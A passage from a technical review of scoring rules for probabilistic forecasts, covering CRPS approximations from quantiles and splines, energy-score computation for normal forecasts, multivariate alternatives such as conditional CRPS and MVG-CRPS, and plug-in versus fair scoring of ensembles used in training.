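A *spline* is a curve made of polynomial pieces that join at points called knots. If q is a spline, both integrals are integrals of polynomials, and only a has to be found. For a spline made of straight lines, finding a takes one linear equation. *Probabilistic Forecasting with Spline Quantile Function RNNs* (2019) uses this idea to train a recurrent neural network by minimizing the CRPS. The network reads a time series step by step and outputs the shape of an increasing spline, so nobody has to choose a family of distributions beforehand.

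A histogram and a spline made of straight lines describe the same distributions. The gust forecast above has the quantiles 0, 10, 20 and 40 at the levels 0, 0.2, 0.7 and 1, and the quantile formula also gives 5.34. With a histogram, the forecaster fixes the values where the pieces meet and the model predicts the probabilities between them, whereas a spline model can place those values freely.

### When a few quantiles stand in for the distribution

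Many forecasters publish only a few quantiles. The evaluator can turn these into a full distribution or score the quantiles directly.

*Sample-Efficient Omniprediction for Proper Losses* (2025) does the first with sales forecasts. It draws straight lines between the quantiles and sets F to 0 below the lowest one and to 1 from the highest one onward, which puts all the probability of each tail on a single value. (The printed formula compares sales with the levels at both ends, where it should use the quantiles.) If outcomes follow N(0,1) and the forecaster reports its nine true deciles, the expected CRPS of the resulting distribution is 0.569, against 0.564 for N(0,1). Almost all of the difference comes from the tails, and it is small because the CRPS gives them little weight. But the distribution is useless for estimating the probability of an extreme outcome.

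The method also requires the quantiles to be in order. Models that predict several quantiles at once sometimes put, say, the 80% quantile above the 90% one, which is called *quantile crossing*. In *Learning Quantile Functions without Quantile Crossing*, Park, Maddix and colleagues (2021) propose a family of quantile functions that cannot cross and that extend beyond the levels used in training.

The second approach starts from the quantile form of the CRPS, which is twice the average of the standard quantile penalty over all levels. *Interpretable random forest models through forward variable selection* (2020) derives this from the threshold form by substituting τ = F(u) and integrating by parts. With K quantiles, the usual approximation is twice the average of their penalties. The choice of levels affects this approximation more than one might expect. The next table compares two sets of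 nine levels for the forecast N(0,1).

| Outcome | Exact CRPS | Levels 0.1, 0.2, …, 0.9 | Levels 1/18, 3/18, …, 17/18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.234 | 0.247 | 0.233 |
| 2 | 1.453 | 1.602 | 1.470 |
| 5 | 4.436 | 4.602 | 4.470 |
| Long-run average, if outcomes follow N(0,1) | 0.564 | 0.617 | 0.569 |

The deciles leave out the levels below 0.05 and above 0.95, where the average penalty is smallest, so the long-run average comes out 9% too high. The second set uses the midpoints of nine equal parts of the range from 0 to 1, which reduces the error to 0.8%. The score from the second set is also the exact CRPS of an ensemble whose nine members are the quantiles at those levels.

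If an evaluator scores one forecaster by the normal formula and another from published deciles, the second would look 9% worse even if their forecasts were identical. The evaluator should score every forecaster on the same quantile levels, because a 9% error is harmless if it is the same for everyone.

Even then, the approximation depends only on the forecast's quantiles at the chosen levels. For example, stretching N(0,1) by a factor of 10 above its 90% quantile moves the 99% quantile from 2.3 to 11.7. The nine deciles don't change, so the approximate score is the same for every outcome, but the exact CRPS is worse by 0.019 on average when outcomes follow N(0,1). Each quantile penalty is lowest on average at the true quantile, so the approximation gives forecasters no reason to misreport the deciles, but it is not strictly proper for the whole distribution. The same holds for the *weighted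 interval score*, a common score for forecasts given as a median and several prediction intervals, because with its usual weights it is a rearrangement of the same average.

### Software, and how to check a formula

The R package scoringRules covers every family in the table. R-universe's *Package 'scoringRules'* also lists the log-Laplace, log-logistic, binomial, hypergeometric, uniform and two-piece distributions, mixtures of normals, and truncated and censored versions of the normal, logistic and t. Jordan and colleagues add exact gradients for the normal, logistic and t families to speed up fitting by minimum CRPS.

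The *API reference* for the Python package scoringrules lists a similar set of functions, plus one for the censored shifted gamma distribution, which moves a gamma distribution to the left and censors it at zero to model rain. The package's functions for the threshold-weighted CRPS accept only ensembles, so for a normal, logistic or t forecast you get that score exactly from the censored formulas. The reference labels the function that computes the CRPS from quantiles as an approximation.

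torch_crps, a package for the neural network framework PyTorch, has closed forms for only the normal and Student's t distributions. Its project page, PyPI's *torch crps*, says that its author knows of no package with a closed form for the gamma distribution, and estimates that score from 2,000 random draws. However, scoringRules and scoringrules both have the exact formula.

Printed formulas need checking even in good references. Three errors or omissions are worth knowing:

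* scoringrules' *Parametric forecast distributions* omits the square on B(½, ν/2) in the constant for truncated and censored t distributions. With five degrees of freedom and no actual truncation, the printed formula gives 0.134 at the centre, where the correct score is 0.257.
* The same page allows any positive ν for the t distribution and any ξ for the generalised extreme value distribution, while Jordan and colleagues require ν > 1 and ξ < 1.
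* Both references print the hypergeometric formula, for the number of marked items in a sample, as a sum from 0 to the number of unmarked items. It should run up to the size of the sample. With 10 marked items, 2 unmarked and a sample of 5, the printed sum is zero for every outcome.

These are errors on the page, and the code may well be right. *Files in scoringRules* shows that the R package has separate test files for many of the families.

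Two quick tests catch most mistakes in a CRPS formula. The first checks the slope. For any continuous forecast with distribution function F, the CRPS changes with the outcome y at the rate 2F(y) − 1, so the score at y + 0.01 minus the score at y − 0.01, divided by 0.02, should be very close to that rate. For N(0,1) at y = 1, the slope is 0.683, but the misprinted normal formula gives −0.401. The slope is negative below the forecast's median and positive above it, so the CRPS is lowest when the outcome equals the median.

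The slope test cannot detect a wrong constant, such as the missing square, so the second test compares one value with the numerical integral of F² up to y plus the integral of (1 − F)² beyond y. The two parts should be integrated separately because the integrand jumps at y, and integrating across the jump loses accuracy.

Random draws give a cruder check of the formula. For the forecast N(2, 3²) and the outcomes 0, 1 and 2, Jordan and colleagues obtained 1.216, 0.833 and 0.710 from 10,000 draws each, and the formula gives 1.214, 0.833 and 0.701. A check this precise can reveal a missing factor of 2, but not a small error in a constant.

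## Why does the energy score rarely have a closed form, and what can replace it?

For vector outcomes, the absolute value in the CRPS becomes a Euclidean length, and nearly all the closed forms in the previous section no longer apply. *Evaluating the Discrimination Ability of Proper Multivariate Scoring Rules* (2021) notes that the energy score generally has no closed form, so evaluators estimate it by simulation. Kneissl and colleagues say the same of the multivariate normal distribution. For a normal forecast, though, a single integral gives the score to nearly machine precision in any number of dimensions, so simulation is unnecessary.

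### The mean length of a normal vector

Let the forecast be N(μ,Σ) with d coordinates. Write M(m,Σ) for the mean length E|Z| of a normal vector Z with mean m and covariance Σ. The difference X − y has mean μ − y and covariance Σ, while X − X' has mean zero and covariance 2Σ, which makes it √2 times as long on average as a centred vector with covariance Σ. Hence

energy score = M(μ − y, Σ) − M(0,Σ)/√2.

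In one dimension, |Z| is a straight line on each side of zero, so we can solve the integral by splitting it at zero. In several dimensions, |Z| = √(Z₁² + … + Z_d²), and the square root of a sum does not factor into separate terms for each coordinate. The Gaussian kernel turns the same sum of squares into a product with one factor per coordinate, which is why its score has a closed form for every covariance matrix.

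Symmetry removes the difficulty when all coordinates are independent with the same variance, Σ = σ²I. The length then follows a noncentral chi distribution, whose mean is known:

M(m, σ²I) = σ√2 · Γ((d+1)/2)/Γ(d/2) · ₁F₁(−½; d/2; −|m|²/(2σ²)).

Here ₁F₁ is the confluent hypergeometric function, which is available in numerical libraries and equals 1 when its last argument is 0. For the forecast N(0,I) in two dimensions and the outcome y = 0, the observation term is √2 Γ(3/2) = 1.2533, the self term is 1.2533/√2 = 0.8862, and the score is 0.367. For an outcome at distance 2 from the centre, the observation term is 2.2724 and the score is 1.386.

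*corrscore* (Nguyen, 2026) uses this formula in a Python package for scoring forecasts of correlation matrices. The package computes the score exactly for a forecast that consists of a few candidate matrices, each with independent normal errors of equal variance in its entries. For a general ensemble, it sums over pairs of members instead.

Correlation breaks the symmetry, but in two dimensions with y = μ a classical function still gives the answer, because M(0,Σ) equals the perimeter of an ellipse divided by 2√(2π). The semi-axes of the ellipse are the square roots of the eigenvalues of Σ. With unit variances and a correlation of 0.8, the eigenvalues are 1.8 and 0.2, the perimeter is 5.977, M is 1.192 and the score is 0.349. For other outcomes or more coordinates, the usual libraries have no function for the general case.

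An evaluator can also change the distance to suit the covariance. *Energy-Tweedie* (Leban, 2025) shows that the energy score stays strictly proper when √(xᵀAx) replaces the Euclidean length, for any fixed positive definite matrix A. If A is the inverse of a long-run covariance matrix C, every forecast with covariance σ²C reduces to the symmetric case, which has a closed form. A must not depend on the forecast, because a forecaster could then improve the score by issuing a distribution that is far too wide. The same problem arises when a bandwidth is taken from the forecast.

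### One integral for any covariance

The square root can be replaced by exponentials, which do factor. For any q ≥ 0,

√q = (1/(2√π)) ∫₀^∞ (1 − exp(−tq)) t^(−3/2) dt.

To see this, substitute s = tq. The factor √q comes out, and what remains is the integral of (1 − exp(−s)) s^(−3/2), which integration by parts reduces to 2Γ(½) = 2√π. Now set q = |Z|² and take the expectation inside the integral:

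M(m,Σ) = (1/(2√π)) ∫₀^∞ [1 − E exp(−t|Z|²)] t^(−3/2) dt.

The remaining expectation is the familiar Gaussian integral. If λ_j are the eigenvalues of Σ and m_j the coordinates of m along the eigenvectors,

E exp(−t|Z|²) = Πⱼ (1 + 2tλⱼ)^(−1/2) exp(−t mⱼ²/(1 + 2tλⱼ)).

The integral over d variables is now an integral over one variable. Setting t = 1/(2l²) and combining the two terms of the score gives the identity from an earlier section: the energy score is a constant times the integral of the Gaussian MMD score over all bandwidths l. For a normal forecast, each of those MMD scores has a closed form.

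For N(0,I) in two dimensions and y = 0, the integral can be done by hand:

energy score = (1/√(2π)) ∫₀^∞ [2/(l² + 1) − 2/(l² + 2)] dl = √(π/2) (1 − 1/√2) = 0.367.

The integral generally has to be computed numerically, so this is not a closed form. It is exact for practical purposes because the integrand is smooth and the error falls exponentially as points are added. With l = exp(s), we can sum the integrand (including the factor l from the change of variable) at the 49 points s = −18, −17.5, …, 6 and multiply by the spacing, 0.5. For the example, this gives the score with an error of about 10⁻⁸. Simulating the observation term alone to that accuracy would take about 4 × 10¹⁵ draws. Outcomes far from the centre need a longer range of s, because the integrand then falls off more slowly.

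After one eigenvalue decomposition, evaluating the integrand at each point takes a product of d factors. For large d, the decomposition can be avoided by computing a determinant and solving a linear system at each point. Both are fast if the covariance is a diagonal matrix plus one of low rank, a common choice for neural networks that forecast hundreds of series. The same integral works for forecasts that are not normal, as long as their coordinates are independent and each has a known Gaussian-kernel embedding, as with a uniform distribution on a box.

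### Closed slices, open average

An earlier section described the energy score in the plane as π/2 times the average CRPS over directions. In d dimensions, with θ a random direction of length 1, the same argument gives

energy score = c_d × average over θ of CRPS(θ·X, θ·y), with c_d = √π Γ((d+1)/2)/Γ(d/2).

The constant is π/2 in two dimensions, 2 in three dimensions and about 12.5 in 100 dimensions. If X is normal, θ·X is also normal, with mean θ·μ and variance θᵀΣθ. Every slice therefore has the closed form from the previous section, but the average over directions has no closed form.

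In the plane, a few directions are enough to approximate the energy score closely. With a correlation of 0.8 and y = μ, the exact score is 0.34920. Averaging over the two coordinate axes gives 0.367, the same as for independent coordinates, because neither projection depends on the correlation. Adding the two diagonals gives 0.3477, and eight equally spaced directions give 0.34917.

In high dimensions no such grid is feasible, so the evaluator must choose directions at random. The average over them is then an estimate, but it is less noisy than an estimate from forecast draws. In the example, estimating the whole score from one random direction gives a standard deviation of 0.11, while estimating the observation term from one draw of X gives 0.76.

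An evaluator can also fix a finite set of directions in advance and use them for every forecaster. The resulting score is a sum of kernel scores, so it is proper. It is strictly proper among normal forecasts if the directions determine the mean and covariance, which takes d(d+1)/2 well-chosen directions, or three in the plane. Forecasters of many related time series often use only the direction (1, 1, …, 1) by reporting CRPS-sum, the CRPS of the total over all series. CRPS-sum rewards the right variance of the total but does not measure any other aspect of the dependence between the series.

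### Scores that do have a closed form

The easiest substitute is the sum of the CRPS of each coordinate. This is the energy score with the Euclidean length replaced by the sum of absolute coordinate differences, and it has a closed form whenever the CRPS of each coordinate does. It is proper, but it depends only on the marginal distributions, so it gives the forecasts with correlations 0 and 0.8 the same score for every outcome.

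*Conditional CRPS*, which Roordink and Hess introduced in 2023, restores the dependence by letting the forecast use part of the outcome. In two dimensions it is

CRPS(P(Y₁), y₁) + CRPS(P(Y₂ | Y₁ = y₁), y₂).

For a normal forecast, the distribution of Y₂ given y₁ is normal with mean μ₂ + ρ(σ₂/σ₁)(y₁ − μ₁) and variance (1 − ρ²)σ₂². (The paper prints (1 − ρ)²σ₂², which at ρ = 0.8 is a ninth of the correct value.) With forecast means 0, variances 1 and correlation 0.8, the outcome (1, 1) scores 0.60 + 0.17 = 0.77, while (1, −1), which is very unlikely under the forecast, scores 0.60 + 1.46 = 2.06. The sum of marginal CRPS values is 1.20 for both outcomes.

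The general version takes a list of pairs, each made up of a coordinate and a set of other coordinates to condition on, and sums the corresponding CRPS values. Any list gives a proper score, because each term is an ordinary CRPS averaged over the true distribution of the conditioning values. Roordink and Hess prove that the score is strictly proper among discrete distributions, and among continuous ones, if the list contains a full chain: one coordinate alone, a second given the first, a third given both, and so on. Closed forms exist for the normal, log-normal, Student's t and Dirichlet distributions and for mixtures of normals.

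Some lists give different forecasts the same score. To test sensitivity to correlation, Roordink and Hess use only "1 given 2" and "2 given 1", which contain no chain because neither term is unconditional. If a forecast puts probability p on (0,0) and 1 − p on (1,1), each coordinate determines the other, so the score is zero for every p whichever point occurs. For their neural networks they use every coordinate alone and every coordinate given one other, which avoids inverting large matrices. This list determines a normal forecast completely, but it depends only on pairs of coordinates. A forecast of three fair coins in which the third shows heads exactly when the other two agree therefore gets the same score as a forecast of three independent fair coins.

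The order of a chain matters too. If σ₁ = 1, σ₂ = 10 and the correlation is 0.8, ignoring the correlation worsens the expected score by 2.26 when the score conditions the second coordinate on the first, but by only 0.226 when it conditions the first on the second. Conditional CRPS usually can't score an ensemble either. Unless some member matches y₁ exactly, the conditional distribution doesn't exist and the score is defined to be infinite.

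Zheng and Sun (2024), in *MVG-CRPS*, instead take the directions from the forecast, adding up the CRPS along the eigenvectors of its covariance, where the coordinates of a normal forecast are independent. The score is strictly proper among normal distributions, even though the directions depend on the forecast. If the true covariance is T, the best variance to report along each direction u is uᵀTu, and the expected score is then the sum of √(uᵀTu) over the directions, divided by √π. This sum is smallest when the directions are the eigenvectors of T, because the square root is concave and the eigenvalues are the most unequal variances that any set of perpendicular directions can have.

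When eigenvalues coincide, the eigenvectors are not unique, and the method's score can depend on which ones are chosen. For the forecast N(0,I) and the outcome (1, 1), the score is 1.205 with eigenvectors along the coordinate axes and 1.155 with eigenvectors along the diagonals. So two almost identical forecasts, one with variances 1.001 and 1 and the other with a correlation of 0.001, differ in score by about 0.05. Evaluators should not rank forecasters with a score that jumps like this, though the jumps may matter less in training.

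The *Dawid–Sebastiani score* uses only the forecast's mean and covariance:

log det Σ + (y − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (y − μ).

The Dawid–Sebastiani score can be computed for any forecast with a known mean and covariance matrix. For normal forecasts it is twice the logarithmic score, apart from a constant. It is strictly proper only within families whose members are determined by their mean and covariance, such as the normal family. It also penalizes outliers quadratically, which most users of the CRPS want to avoid. The score uses the inverse of the covariance matrix, which exists for an ensemble only if there are more members than coordinates.

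The table compares these scores for outcomes with unit variances and a correlation of 0.8, when a forecaster assumes independence but is otherwise correct. The last column gives the number of outcomes needed for the honest forecaster's average lead to reach two standard errors.

| Score | Strictly proper among | Excess | Excess as a share of the honest score | Outcomes needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
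| Energy score | all distributions with a finite mean | 0.025 | 2.9% | 9 |
| Gaussian MMD score, l = 1 | all distributions | 0.036 | 5.9% | 7 |
| Sum of marginal CRPS | none of the families here | 0 | 0% | never |
| Conditional CRPS, second given first | discrete or continuous, finite mean | 0.226 | 25% | 12 |
| MVG-CRPS | normal | 0.119 | 12% | 13 |
| Dawid–Sebastiani | normal | 1.02 | depends on a constant | 10 |

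Zheng and Sun, like Roordink and Hess, recommend their scores partly because these react more strongly to wrong correlations than the energy score does. The fourth column shows this stronger reaction, but the fifth doesn't support the recommendation. Conditional CRPS raises the penalty ninefold but the noise even more, so it needs slightly more outcomes to expose the error. A larger penalty does help when wrong correlations compete with other errors, for example when ranking imperfect forecasters or training a model too simple to get everything right.

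In this table, only the Gaussian kernel gives a score that is strictly proper, has a closed form and also works for ensembles. However, it needs a bandwidth, which has to grow with the number of coordinates, and its penalty levels off for distant outcomes.

### Training models on closed-form scores

Closed forms matter most in training, where simulation takes a lot of computation. *Regions of Reliability in the Evaluation of Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts* (2023) gives two ways to estimate the energy score from m draws of a d-dimensional forecast. One compares all pairs of draws and takes time proportional to dm². The other uses each draw in only one pair, so it takes time proportional to dm but discards the information in the other pairs.

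In one dimension, the energy score has an exact formula even for mixtures of normals. In *Energy Score-Guided Neural Gaussian Mixture Model for Predictive Uncertainty Quantification*, Yang, Ji and colleagues (2026) train a network on a weighted average of the logarithmic score and the exact energy score, which in one dimension is the CRPS. The exact score takes about K² operations for K components, so 5 components need 25 pairs, compared with 10,000 for 100 draws. They add the CRPS because of its gradients. For a normal forecast, the slope of the logarithmic score in the mean is (μ − y)/σ². For an error of 1, this slope is 10,000 times larger at σ = 0.1 than at σ = 10, so the network keeps improving the easy cases and neglects the noisy ones. Under the CRPS, the two slopes are 1 and 0.08.

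Zheng and Sun tested their multivariate loss on 13 sets of related time series, such as electricity use and traffic. They used three losses to train GPVar, a recurrent network that forecasts all series jointly as one normal distribution. The table shows the results for three of the sets.

| Data | Loss | CRPS-sum | Minutes per pass through the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | logarithmic score | 0.0419 | 0.40 |
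| | sampled energy score | 0.0616 | 11.17 |
| | MVG-CRPS | 0.0249 | 0.38 |
| Exchange rates | logarithmic score | 0.0207 | 0.25 |
| | sampled energy score | 0.0030 | 10.20 |
| | MVG-CRPS | 0.0041 | 0.29 |
| Traffic | logarithmic score | 0.0742 | 0.94 |
| | sampled energy score | 0.0505 | 14.92 |
| | MVG-CRPS | 0.0868 | 0.92 |

MVG-CRPS gave a better CRPS-sum than the logarithmic score on 12 of the 13 sets, and a better one than the sampled energy score on 8. With a transformer in place of the recurrent network, the counts were 11 and 7. MVG-CRPS and the sampled energy score are therefore about equally accurate, and the main advantage of MVG-CRPS is speed. A pass through the data took 16 to 71 times longer with the sampled energy score. However, this compares a closed form with simulation, and the one-integral formula would also remove the simulation while keeping the energy score. It would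 also avoid a limitation that Zheng and Sun report, that their eigenvalue decomposition cannot exploit a covariance of low rank plus a diagonal.

Roordink and Hess compared Conditional CRPS with maximum likelihood on seven real data sets, including births, air pollution and solar radiation, scoring each with the energy score and three versions of the variogram score. Networks with a single normal output did better after training on Conditional CRPS in 23 of the 28 comparisons, and networks with mixture outputs did better in 18. Many of the gains were small. On the births data, for instance, the energy score improved from 0.7025 to 0.6969. For numerical stability, Roordink and Hess also replaced the full likelihood in the competing method with the sum of the logarithmic scores of all pairs of coordinates.

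They also trained networks to output 100 points directly by minimizing the energy score of those points. The mixture networks trained on Conditional CRPS had better energy scores than these networks on five of the seven data sets. But on the four sets that forecast only global solar radiation, the mixture networks' variogram score with power 0.5 was 8% to 23% worse. So training on Conditional CRPS, which reacts strongly to correlation, did not reliably produce better dependence.

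Kneissl and colleagues tried several closed forms inside diffusion models, where the network forecasts the noise at each step. They ranked four methods by CRPS on eight standard regression data sets with single-number outcomes. A mixture of normals had the best average rank, 1.6, followed by a single normal at 2.1, a network trained on the sampled energy score at 2.4, and an ordinary diffusion model, which predicts only the mean of the noise, at 3.9. The scores themselves differed moderately. On the power-plant data, the CRPS was 1.81, 1.84, 1.93 and 2.04 in the same order.

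For outcomes with many coordinates, they also tried a normal distribution with correlated coordinates, for which the Gaussian kernel score has a closed form. On two simulated physical systems, each with 256 grid points, this version had a smaller error in the mean than the ordinary diffusion model but a worse CRPS, 0.24 against 0.16 on one and 0.34 against 0.24 on the other. On estimating depth from photographs, it had the best average CRPS rank among four methods and the best score on three of five data sets. All of these CRPS values treat each coordinate separately, so they don't measure whether a model gets the correlations right.

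In one test on forecasts of surface temperature six hours ahead, the versions without correlations had the best CRPS, 0.35, compared with 0.38 for the correlated version and 0.40 for the ordinary model. But the 95% intervals from the versions without correlations contained only 83% to 84% of the observations, compared with 94% for the correlated version. Kneissl and colleagues ran this test only once because of the computation it required, and conclude that there is not yet a principled way to choose between the versions.

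## How should a forecast given as a finite sample be scored?

An evaluator can always score an ensemble exactly by treating it as a distribution, for example one with probability 1/50 on each of 50 members. But to judge the model that produced the members, a weather centre needs the score of the distribution they were drawn from. The ensemble's score is an estimate of that score and is too high on average.

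### What a small ensemble costs

Let the members be x₁, …, x_m. Putting them into the distance form gives the *plug-in score*:

(1/m) Σᵢ h(xᵢ,y) − (1/(2m²)) Σᵢ Σⱼ h(xᵢ,xⱼ).

Suppose the members are independent draws from P. The observation term is then right on average. The double sum runs over m² ordered pairs, but m of them pair a member with itself and contribute zero. The other m(m − 1) pairs contribute E h(X,X') each, on average. The self term therefore comes out at (1 − 1/m) times its true value, and because the formula subtracts it, the plug-in score is too high on average by

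E h(X,X')/(2m).

Scoring m independent members as if they were the whole forecast adds E h(X,X')/(2m) to the expected score. A perfect forecast has a long-run average score of ½ E h(X,X'), so this bias raises its average by a fraction 1/m under every kernel score. For the CRPS of N(0,1), E|X − X'| is 1.128, so ten members add 0.056. This raises the average CRPS of a perfect forecast from 0.564 to 0.621. Its average Gaussian MMD score with a bandwidth of 1 rises from 0.423 to 0.465.

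Scoring more days does not remove this bias. If the forecast is N(0,1) and the outcome is 0, a score from ten members varies between draws with a standard deviation of about 0.09. Averaging over 1,000 days reduces this noise to about 0.003, but the bias is still 0.056.

A bias of this size can reverse the ranking of two systems. In the next table, the outcomes follow N(0,1). One system draws ten members from the true distribution, and the other draws 50 members from a distribution whose spread is 50% too large.

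| Forecast | Members | Expected plug-in CRPS | Expected CRPS of the underlying distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| N(0,1) | 10 | 0.621 | 0.564 |
| N(0,1.5²) | 50 | 0.609 | 0.592 |

Both columns are valid. Someone who receives only the ten members and treats them as the whole distribution gets a slightly worse forecast than someone who receives the 50. For example, the ten members give zero probability to any outcome above the largest of them, but such an outcome occurs one time in 11 even if the system is perfect. scoringrules' *Ensemble forecasts* uses the plug-in score by default because decision makers have to work with the members they have. But a weather centre choosing between two models should use the last column, because it can run the better model with more members.

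The plug-in score always rewards a forecaster for adding members. For a perfect normal forecast, going from m members to m + 1 lowers the expected CRPS by 0.564/(m(m + 1)). Zawadzki and Lahaie, who pay forecasters for submitted samples, therefore propose a small fee per member to keep submissions at a manageable size. With a fee of 0.001 per member, the forecaster in this example does best to stop at 24 members.

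### The fair estimator

To remove the bias, average only over pairs of different members:

(1/m) Σᵢ h(xᵢ,y) − (1/(2m(m − 1))) Σᵢ Σⱼ h(xᵢ,xⱼ).

This is the *fair estimator*. If the members are independent draws from P, its expected value is exactly S_k(P,y). Christopher Ferro introduced fair scores, whose expected value is best when the members are drawn from the distribution of the outcome.

For the earlier ensemble with members 1 and 3 and the outcome 2, the observation term is 1. The self term is ½ in the plug-in score and 1 in the fair one, so the plug-in CRPS is 0.5 and the fair CRPS is 0. Zero is the best possible CRPS, although the ensemble was not certain of 2. Members at −100 and 100 would also have a fair CRPS of 0. With two members, the fair CRPS is zero whenever the outcome lies between them, and otherwise it is the distance from the outcome to the nearer member.

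Such a score can still be right on average. If the two members and the outcome all come from the same distribution, each of the three values is equally likely to be the middle one, so the outcome falls outside the pair two times in three. For N(0,1), an outcome outside the pair is on average 0.846 from the nearer member, and two thirds of 0.846 is 0.564, the correct expected CRPS. With a wider forecast, the outcome falls between the members more often, but when it falls outside, it is farther from the nearer member on average.

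The fair CRPS is never negative, because it is an average over pairs of different members of

½ (|xᵢ − y| + |xⱼ − y| − |xᵢ − xⱼ|),

and by the triangle inequality each of these terms is at least zero. The same holds for the energy score. It does not hold for the Gaussian MMD score. With members −1 and 1, an outcome of 0 and a bandwidth of 1, the plug-in MMD score is 0.355 and the fair one is −0.078. An evaluator should leave negative values as they are, because replacing them by zero would bias the average again.

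### Sorting the members

Computing the double sum directly takes m² steps. For single numbers, sorting is much faster. Let x₍₁₎ ≤ … ≤ x₍ₘ₎ be the sorted members. The i-th smallest is the larger value in i − 1 pairs and the smaller value in m − i pairs, so

Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| = 2 Σᵢ (2i − m − 1) x₍ᵢ₎.

The whole score then becomes a single sum:

CRPS = (2/m) Σᵢ (1{y ≤ x₍ᵢ₎} − aᵢ)(x₍ᵢ₎ − y),

with aᵢ = (2i − 1)/(2m) for the plug-in score and aᵢ = (i − 1)/(m − 1) for the fair one. For members 1 and 3 and the outcome 2, the two versions give 0.5 and 0, as before. Sorting takes on the order of m log m steps. At 50 members this saves little, but at 10,000 members it replaces 50 million distances with roughly 130,000 comparisons. The threshold-weighted CRPS works the same way after applying the function v to the members and the outcome.

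Each term in the sum is the standard quantile penalty at level aᵢ, so a forecaster who can choose the members instead of drawing them does best to submit the quantiles at those levels. For the plug-in score these are evenly spaced quantiles, which summarize the distribution sensibly. For the fair score the levels run from 0 to 1, so the forecaster does best to put the lowest and highest members outside the range of likely outcomes. The table gives the expected CRPS of three ten-member ensembles when outcomes follow N(0,1).

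| Ten members | Plug-in CRPS | Fair CRPS |
|---|---|---|
| Independent draws from N(0,1) | 0.621 | 0.564 |
| Quantiles of N(0,1) at levels 0.05, 0.15, …, 0.95 | 0.568 | 0.509 |
| Quantiles at levels 1/9, 2/9, …, 8/9, plus −4 and 4 | 0.609 | 0.498 |

Under the fair score, both chosen ensembles beat the true distribution's own expected score of 0.564. The estimator assumes independent draws, and chosen members are not independent. An evaluator should therefore use the fair score only for systems that are known to produce random draws. If forecasters submit whatever values they like, the plug-in score is the safe choice. (The condition also covers a Bayesian forecast with one simulated outcome for each independent posterior draw of a model's parameters, since these outcomes are draws from the predictive mixture.)

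### Large ensembles of vectors

Vectors have no natural order to sort by, so computing the energy score of an ensemble of m members with d coordinates each takes about m²d/2 multiplications. Several methods reduce this computation when the ensemble is large.

| Method | Scores it works for | Cost grows like | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | every kernel score | m²d | exact for the ensemble |
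| Sorting | CRPS, threshold-weighted CRPS | m log m | exact for the ensemble |
| Each member in one pair only | every kernel score | md | estimate |
| L random directions, sorting along each | energy score | L m(d + log m) | estimate |
| D random frequencies | bounded translation-invariant kernels | Dmd | estimate |

For draws from N(0,1), the estimate of the CRPS self term has a variance of about 0.36/m when each member is used in only one pair, compared with 0.16/m when all pairs are used, so it needs more than twice as many draws for the same precision. Using each member once is worthwhile if draws are quick to generate, but not if each one requires a long computer simulation.

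Zawadzki and Lahaie tested a similar shortcut for a Gaussian kernel, sampling 5m of the m² pairs at random. The outcomes were three-dimensional and came from mixtures of Laplace distributions. With all pairs, the error of the score fell as m^(−1.21), so ten times as many members cut the error by a factor of 16. With the sampled pairs, it fell as m^(−0.78), a factor of 6. The shortcut was nearly as good as the full score at giving accurate forecasts high scores, which was their main concern.

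The method of random frequencies estimates the MMD score from its frequency formula. For a Gaussian kernel, the weights in that formula form a normal density, so the evaluator can draw D frequencies from it and average the squared gaps between the members' average wave and the outcome's wave. This avoids evaluating the kernel for every pair of members. For the forecast N(0,1), the outcome 0 and a bandwidth of 1, the error from drawing the frequencies has a standard deviation of about 0.24/√D, or 0.0075 for 1,000 frequencies. Part of this error cancels in comparisons if the evaluator uses the same frequencies for every forecaster.

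*Kernel quadrature* reduces the number of members instead of the number of pairs. It replaces random draws by a few chosen points with unequal weights, picked so that the weighted points have nearly the same mean embedding as the forecast. For points z₁, …, z_n, the best weights w solve the linear equations

Σⱼ k(zᵢ,zⱼ) wⱼ = K_P(zᵢ), for i = 1, …, n.

For N(0,1), the Gaussian kernel with bandwidth 1, and the points −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, the weights are 0.058, 0.239, 0.402, 0.239 and 0.058. At the outcome 0, these weighted points give a score of 0.16311, compared with the exact value of 0.16314. Their squared MMD from N(0,1) is 0.000024, and a random sample would need about 17,000 draws to get that close on average. For the CRPS, even equal weights do well. The ten evenly spaced quantiles in the earlier table have an expected score only 0.004 above the exact 0.564, and a random sample would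 need about 140 draws to match that.

The equations require K_P at the chosen points. If K_P has no closed form, the evaluator can estimate it from a large pool of draws, which takes computation proportional to the size of the pool. The score then includes the pool's sampling error, however well the points are chosen. A cruder practice in machine learning, which takes less computation, is to draw about 100 outcomes and average the penalties of the nine deciles. This causes a 9% error for a perfect normal forecast, and more draws don't remove it.

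### Training on two members

The size bias does the most damage when the score is a training loss. Every additional member requires another pass through the network, so developers use very few. Suppose a network can produce draws from N(0,σ²) for any σ, the outcomes follow N(0,1), and the loss is the plug-in CRPS of m draws. The expected loss is

√(2(1 + σ²)/π) − cσ/√π, with c = 1 − 1/m,

which is smallest at σ² = c²/(2 − c²). With two members, this gives σ = 0.38. The network would learn a spread less than half as large as it should be, however much data it saw. The fair score has c = 1 and gives σ = 1.

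Lang, Alexe and colleagues at the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) found the fair score risky in a different way when they built the ensemble forecasting model that *AIFS-CRPS* (2024) describes. If all members but one equal the observed value, the fair CRPS is zero wherever the last member is. Training then has no reason to correct that member. Exact ties are rare with precise numbers, but large networks usually train with 16-bit numbers, where they become more likely. Lang and colleagues therefore use the *almost fair CRPS*, a weighted average of the two versions:

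α × fair CRPS + (1 − α) × plug-in CRPS, with α = 0.95.

For members 1 and 3 and the outcome 2, the score is 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025. With two members, one exactly right and the other 10 degrees off, it is 0.125 degrees. This penalty is small, but it is enough to bring a stray member back. A little of the old bias remains, since c is now 1 − (1 − α)/m. The table gives the spread that the network in the example would learn.

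| Members per training step | Plug-in CRPS | Almost fair CRPS, α = 0.95 | Fair CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.95 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.63 | 0.98 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.83 | 0.99 | 1 |

Lang and colleagues also compute the loss as a sum over pairs, where each term has the form of the triangle inequality above and is therefore non-negative. This avoids subtracting two large, nearly equal sums in low precision.

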